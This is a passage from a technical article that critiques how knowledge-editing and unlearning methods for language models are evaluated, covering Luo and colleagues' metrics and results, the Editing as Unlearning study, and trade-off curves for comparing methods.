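$$\text{CCR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}d\big(p_{\theta'}(x),\,p_{\theta}(x)\big)\qquad\qquad\text{RR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_{\theta'}(x)=y_{\theta}(x)\big]$$

Luo and colleagues measure over-spreading with the *Collateral Change Ratio* (CCR), the average distance *d* between the model's outputs before and after the intervention. One distance they allow is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't. They measure under-spreading with *Residual Retention* (RR), the share of questions on which the model still gives its old answer.

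The table applies this version to three invented outcomes of the edit that moves Lindt to Tessam:

| Related question | Before | Correct edit | Edit that doesn't spread | Edit that spreads "Tessam" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of Lindt's employer | Graz | Lyon | Graz | Tessam |
| Country of Lindt's employer | Austria | France | Austria | Tessam |
| Is Lindt Orvel's chief chemist? | yes | no | yes | yes |
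| Do Lindt and Birk work for the same company? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Lindt's birthplace | Porto | Porto | Porto | Tessam |
| Birk's employer | Orvel | Orvel | Orvel | Tessam |
| Right answers after the edit | – | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| CCR | – | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| RR | – | 33% | 100% | 33% |

The perfect edit and the worst one get the same scores because these measures, like Liu and colleagues' before-and-after comparison, don't measure whether an answer *should* have changed. The two measures always add up to 100% here, so the second adds no information. Unlearning has a similar problem. If a method removes F1 and F5 cleanly, the model should decline the first four questions and answer the last two as before, which gives an RR of 33%. An RR of zero would look better but would mean the model had also lost Lindt's birthplace and Birk's employer.

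In the experiments, Luo and colleagues replaced both measures with a simpler one, accuracy on multi-hop questions. According to their appendix, over-spreading after an edit is one minus this accuracy, and under-spreading after unlearning is the accuracy itself. A model that gets 25% of the multi-hop questions right would therefore show 75% over-spreading after an edit, or 25% under-spreading after unlearning.

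The over-spreading score also depends on which answers count as right. If the key lists the new answers, an edit that doesn't spread at all gets Graz and Austria wrong, and the formula gives it a score of 100%. If the key lists the old answers, a correct edit also scores 100%.

The published graphs of the two measures have axes from 18% to 28% and from 72% to 82%, which mirror each other around 50%. Accuracy on questions about the subject is mostly well below 70% elsewhere in the paper, so the graph labelled CCR may show accuracy, and the one labelled RR may show 100% minus accuracy. That would be the reverse of the paper's written method for calculating them.

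### The reported results

Luo and colleagues tested 13 models from the Llama, Qwen, QwQ, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek families, ranging from 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. They used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning, with 1 to 10,000 training samples at each level of the graph. They tested knowledge outside the subject with MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions.

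They conclude that editing tends to spread too far and unlearning not far enough. Within the subject, editing raised accuracy to as much as 50% to 60% in economics, while accuracy after unlearning stayed at or below 30%. Outside the subject, unlearning kept accuracy between 63% and 82%, while editing often lowered accuracy.

They also describe a *consistency collapse*, in which accuracy on direct questions levelled off or fell as the number of training samples grew, while accuracy on reverse questions stayed high. They take this to mean that the model held contradictory facts once the data exceeded its capacity. By their account, editing makes a stronger change than unlearning but reaches this point sooner.

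In a separate test with open-ended questions, GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers sorted the failures into six kinds:

| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The old fact survives | 20% | 35% |
| Other facts change too | 35% | 15% |
| The model contradicts itself | 30% | 12% |
| Unrelated knowledge gets worse | 18% | 10% |
| The model follows instructions less well | 22% | 18% |
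| The model invents more | 5% | 4% |

The table's caption calls these percentages of observed failures, but the editing column adds up to 130% and the unlearning column to 94%. The editing total would make sense if one answer could fail in several ways. The unlearning total would then mean that some failures fit none of the six kinds. Readers can compare the two columns only roughly without knowing what the percentages are based on.

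### Questions that don't depend on the edited fact

The biology questions all concern one fact, the year in which scientists discovered the double helix. One of the paper's examples of an update changes it from 1953 to 1955. Here are the sample questions for the six types, in shortened form:

| Type | Sample question | Intended effect | Effect of the new date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | When was the double helix discovered? | answer changes | answer changes |
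| Comparison | Was it 1953 or 1955? | answer changes | answer changes |
| Reverse | Which molecule turned out in 1953 to be a double helix? | answer changes | still DNA, or no answer |
| Multi-hop | Which scientists discovered the structure of DNA? | answer changes | answer stays the same |
| Conflict | Some sources give 1952, others 1953. Which is right? | either | neither option is right |
| Contextual | This discovery transformed biology. What year was it? | answer stays the same | answer changes |

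Luo and colleagues put multi-hop questions in *Q*⁺, the set whose answers should follow the edit, but Watson and Crick made the discovery whether or not it is moved two years later. The contextual question is in *Q*⁻, although it asks for the date that the edit changes. The reverse question contains the words "double helix", which identify DNA whatever the date. High accuracy on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model holds contradictory facts.

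The levels have the same weakness. The leaf questions are about how the double helix influenced medicine, forensic science or agriculture, and none of those answers depends on the year. The question about the year is a leaf question in the paper's opening diagram but a root question in its list of templates. So a difference between levels doesn't show how far a change spread along a chain of dependent facts. This may be why Luo and colleagues report in their introduction that over-spreading is worst at the higher levels, but in their results that it is worst at the lower ones.

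Capacity is also an unlikely cause of the collapse. The samples for a subject all rephrase material about one fact, so 10,000 of them don't give the model 10,000 things to store. If capacity were the limit, the largest model should tolerate the most samples. But Mistral-Large, with 123 billion parameters, fell from 82% on MMLU after one sample to between 23% and 27% after ten, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama stayed at 63% in nearly every test with ten.

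### Twenty-four questions per score

Nearly all the scores within a subject are multiples of 1/24, such as 4.17%, 8.33% and 12.5%, so each is probably based on 24 questions. A model that guessed at random would get between 2 and 10 of them right (8% to 42%) about 97% of the time, and many of the scores fall in this range. Luo and colleagues credit editing with making good use of little data because Llama-3-8B reached 25% (six right answers out of 24) after ten samples, compared with 16.7% (four right answers) for unlearning and for LoRA fine-tuning.

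Some of the highest scores probably come from models that had stopped reading the question. Editing Gemma-2B at the root level gave these results:

| Training samples | Biology | History | Economics | Physics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 30.5–30.6% |
| 1,000 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 54.2% | 58.3% | 22.95% each time |

Gemma-2B was probably answering A to almost every question, although its scores make it look as if it learned a great deal about each subject and lost some general knowledge. A is the right answer to 22.9% of MMLU questions, according to the answer counts in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a broken model that answered A to 98.6% of MMLU questions and scored 22.97%. Answering A would also raise Gemma-2B's scores within each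 subject if the right answer there is often A, as it is in all four sample questions that Luo and colleagues print.

The same 22.95% appears for other models, often with the same four subject scores. Other cells show 26.89% on MMLU and 0% inside the subject. D is the right answer to 26.9% of MMLU questions, so a model that always answered D would get exactly these scores if D were never the right answer in the generated questions. Part of the apparent trade-off between gains inside a subject and losses outside it therefore comes from models that had broken down.

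In the tables, the rows for 10,000 samples also repeat those for 1,000 almost exactly. For the two Mistral and two Gemma models, the editing and unlearning tables contain nearly identical numbers, although the methods are different. One of the tables may contain copied results, so editing and unlearning can be compared only on the other nine models.

### What remains of the comparison

These are averages over the four subjects for root-level interventions on four of those nine models, with the score after one sample first and the score after 1,000 samples second:

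| Model | Editing, inside subject | Editing, MMLU | Unlearning, inside subject | Unlearning, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.7% → 12.5% | 59% → 26% | 20.8% → 18.8% | 59% → 59% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.7% → 16.7% | 63% → 63% | 15.6% → 16.7% | 63% → 63% |
| QwQ-32B | 16.7% → 14.6% | 77% → 77% | 13.5% → 13.5% | 77% → 77% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.7% → 38.5% | 81% → 81% | 17.7% → 19.4% | 81% → 81% |

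The scores within the subject seem to count the new answers as correct. Otherwise it would be hard to explain why QwQ-32B, which gets 77% on MMLU, scored 0% on the history questions after one unlearning sample. If so, AlphaEdit inserted something into the 70-billion-parameter Llama without harming its general knowledge. It also badly damaged the smallest model in the table and had very little effect on the other two.

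ReLearn did little damage by comparison. On all nine models, MMLU scores stayed within about two points of their level after one sample. ReLearn also changed few answers inside the subject, except on the smallest models. These results therefore show only that AlphaEdit had stronger effects than ReLearn and did more damage at the settings these researchers chose.

Luo and colleagues changed the usual unlearning setup by putting the rewritten fact in the retain set, so the model learns to give the new date. For Lindt, this would mean training the model to answer "Tessam". Their experiment therefore compares two ways of replacing a fact, and can't show how removing a fact compares with replacing it.

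The appendix also reports a test from which Luo and colleagues conclude that unlearning is more disruptive than editing, although the main text calls unlearning the conservative method. After five facts were edited in a row, accuracy on the first fell only from 55.0% to 53.5%, but after five facts were unlearned, it fell from 54.2% to 27.2%. Both conclusions could be true if many samples about one fact and a few samples about many facts cause different kinds of damage. However, the drop after unlearning would be a success if the answer key listed the old answer.

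### Editing a model to answer "I don't know"

A simpler way to compare the two fields is to apply their methods to the same task. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used editing methods to replace the answers in a forget set with refusals. In the invented graph, editing F1 this way would make the model answer that it doesn't know where Mara Lindt works. (This is a different Li from the one who compared real and false changes in MQuAKE.)

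The comparison uses 40 of 217 questions about the real world from TOFU, whose answers the models had learned in pretraining, and 20 of 400 questions about invented contracts from PISTOL, whose answers the models learned through fine-tuning. The score is the share of the listed answer's words that appear in the model's response. It should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set. Before editing or unlearning, it was 0.82 for Llama-2-7B and 0.86 for Mistral-7B on the real facts, and 1.0 for both on the invented ones. Each table cell below gives the forget score, then the retain score. The first three methods come from unlearning and the last three from editing. DPO here means training the model to answer "I don't know".

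| Method | Llama-2, real facts | Mistral, real facts | Llama-2, invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.69 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 |

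Li and colleagues combine the two numbers as 1 − forget + retain. The ideal score is 2, and a model that forgets either nothing or everything scores about 1. For Llama-2 on real facts, AlphaEdit scores 1.61 and WISE 1.48, while the best unlearning method scores 1.32. These scores support their conclusion that some editing methods are strong baselines for removing what a model learned in pretraining.

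The conclusion is less secure for other models. On real facts in Mistral, gradient ascent with a retain loss scores 1.52, beating AlphaEdit (1.40) and WISE (1.08). On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit still has the best combined score of the four methods tested, but its forget score is 0.517, so about half of the listed words still appear. On invented facts in Llama-2, the unlearning methods do better. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge work differently inside a model, which would fit the results of Chew and colleagues.

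Rewording the questions brought some of the answers back. On Llama-2's real facts, AlphaEdit's forget score rose from 0.08 to 0.14, WISE's from 0.28 to 0.46 and DPO's from 0.36 to 0.52. The study doesn't test whether someone could deduce a forgotten fact from the model's other answers. An edit that makes the model refuse may also only suppress the fact, in Xu and colleagues' sense. This seems especially likely with WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate memory.

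### From one score to a curve

Adding the two numbers together hides the choice a developer has to make. On Mistral's real facts, AlphaEdit and DPO both score 1.40, but AlphaEdit preserves more of the retain set (0.66 against 0.43) and leaves more of the forget set (0.26 against 0.03). A developer would prefer DPO for removing a social security number and AlphaEdit for tidying up outdated trivia.

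These differences may come from how each method was tuned rather than from the method itself, because most methods have a setting that makes them stronger or weaker. *Forget What Comes Next* points out that comparisons usually use one checkpoint per method, which shows only one point on that method's trade-off, and that the rule for picking the checkpoint can determine which method appears best.

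Li and colleagues' own results contain an example. ROME and MEMIT ruined the models when they made one edit per question, so the researchers merged several questions into a single edit with one refusal as the answer. Merging more questions means fewer edits and a gentler intervention. With the same 80 questions to forget each time, Llama-2 gave these scores:

| Questions per edit | ROME, forget / retain | ROME, combined | MEMIT, forget / retain | MEMIT, combined |
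|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 / 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.59 / 0.83 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 0.14 / 0.68 | 1.54 | 0.31 / 0.79 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 0.05 / 0.67 | 1.62 | 0.05 / 0.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.02 / 0.42 | 1.40 | 0.07 / 0.71 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 |

ROME would rank first in a paper that tested only eight questions per edit, but MEMIT would rank first by a wide margin in one that tested only four. ROME looked useless in the earlier table, but with five questions per edit, both it and MEMIT match AlphaEdit, which scores 1.64 on the same 80 questions.

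The remedy is to run each method at several strengths, starting from zero, and plot what the model keeps against what it forgets. Let *g*(*s*) be the amount forgotten at strength *s* and *r*(*s*) the amount retained. For any required amount of forgetting *x*, the best result a method can offer is the highest *r* among the strengths that reach it. One simple way to sum up the curve is the area under these best results:

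$$A=\int_0^1\max\{\,r(s):g(s)\ge x\,\}\,dx$$

If no strength reaches *x*, the method contributes nothing at that value. With *g* defined as one minus the forget score and the untouched model included, ROME scores 0.71 and MEMIT 0.74. The maximum is about 0.82 because the untouched model scores no higher than that on the retain set. MEMIT is therefore slightly better overall, and the large gaps in single rows came mostly from the choice of setting.

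Several unlearning papers already report something like this. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) varies the parameter that controls the trade-off and reports the area under the resulting curve with and without normalisation, because curves for differently trained models can start at different points. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) varies the weight of the retain loss, and warns that raising the learning rate or the weight of the forget loss often breaks the model. *Forget What Comes Next* ranks methods by the area under the curve in eight settings.

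The area under the curve can also mislead, because it gives weak forgetting as much weight as strong forgetting. A method can therefore raise its score through results at strengths that nobody would use to remove a social security number. Printing the curve as well is better because it lets readers look at the part they need.

A cutoff for damage has the same kind of problem. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) measures damage by perplexity on the retain set. Perplexity is roughly the number of next tokens the model treats as equally likely. In one test on GPT-2 Medium, the method GRU left the least leakage (38%) but had a perplexity of 79. The paper's own method left 47% leakage at a perplexity of 3.3. A perplexity limit of 10 excludes GRU, so the paper also reports results without the limit.

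Each point on a curve also needs an error range. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) computes these by resampling matched questions from before and after unlearning. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent with a retain loss lowered the forget score by 6.3 points and the retain score by 1.5, while NPO lowered them by 22.9 and 15.8. A third method changed the retain score by +0.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 0.6, which the paper treats as no change. The gradient ascent and NPO results don't show which of those two methods is better, because it is unknown how much gradient ascent would have lowered the retain score if it had lowered the forget score as much as NPO did.

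Evaluating an edit requires measuring whether the model gives the right new answer, as well as whether it forgets the old one and retains other knowledge. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) varies how strongly an editing method lowers the probability of the old fact. More suppression generally made the model worse at giving the new fact, in both the original wording and other wordings, but left unrelated answers stable. A plot of forgetting against retained knowledge would not have shown this decline.

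For F1, a tester would therefore record three things at each strength: how often the model still reveals Orvel, how often it answers Tessam, Lyon and France, and how many of the six facts that neither intervention should affect the model still recalls. Unlearning would do badly on the second because it isn't meant to supply a new employer.
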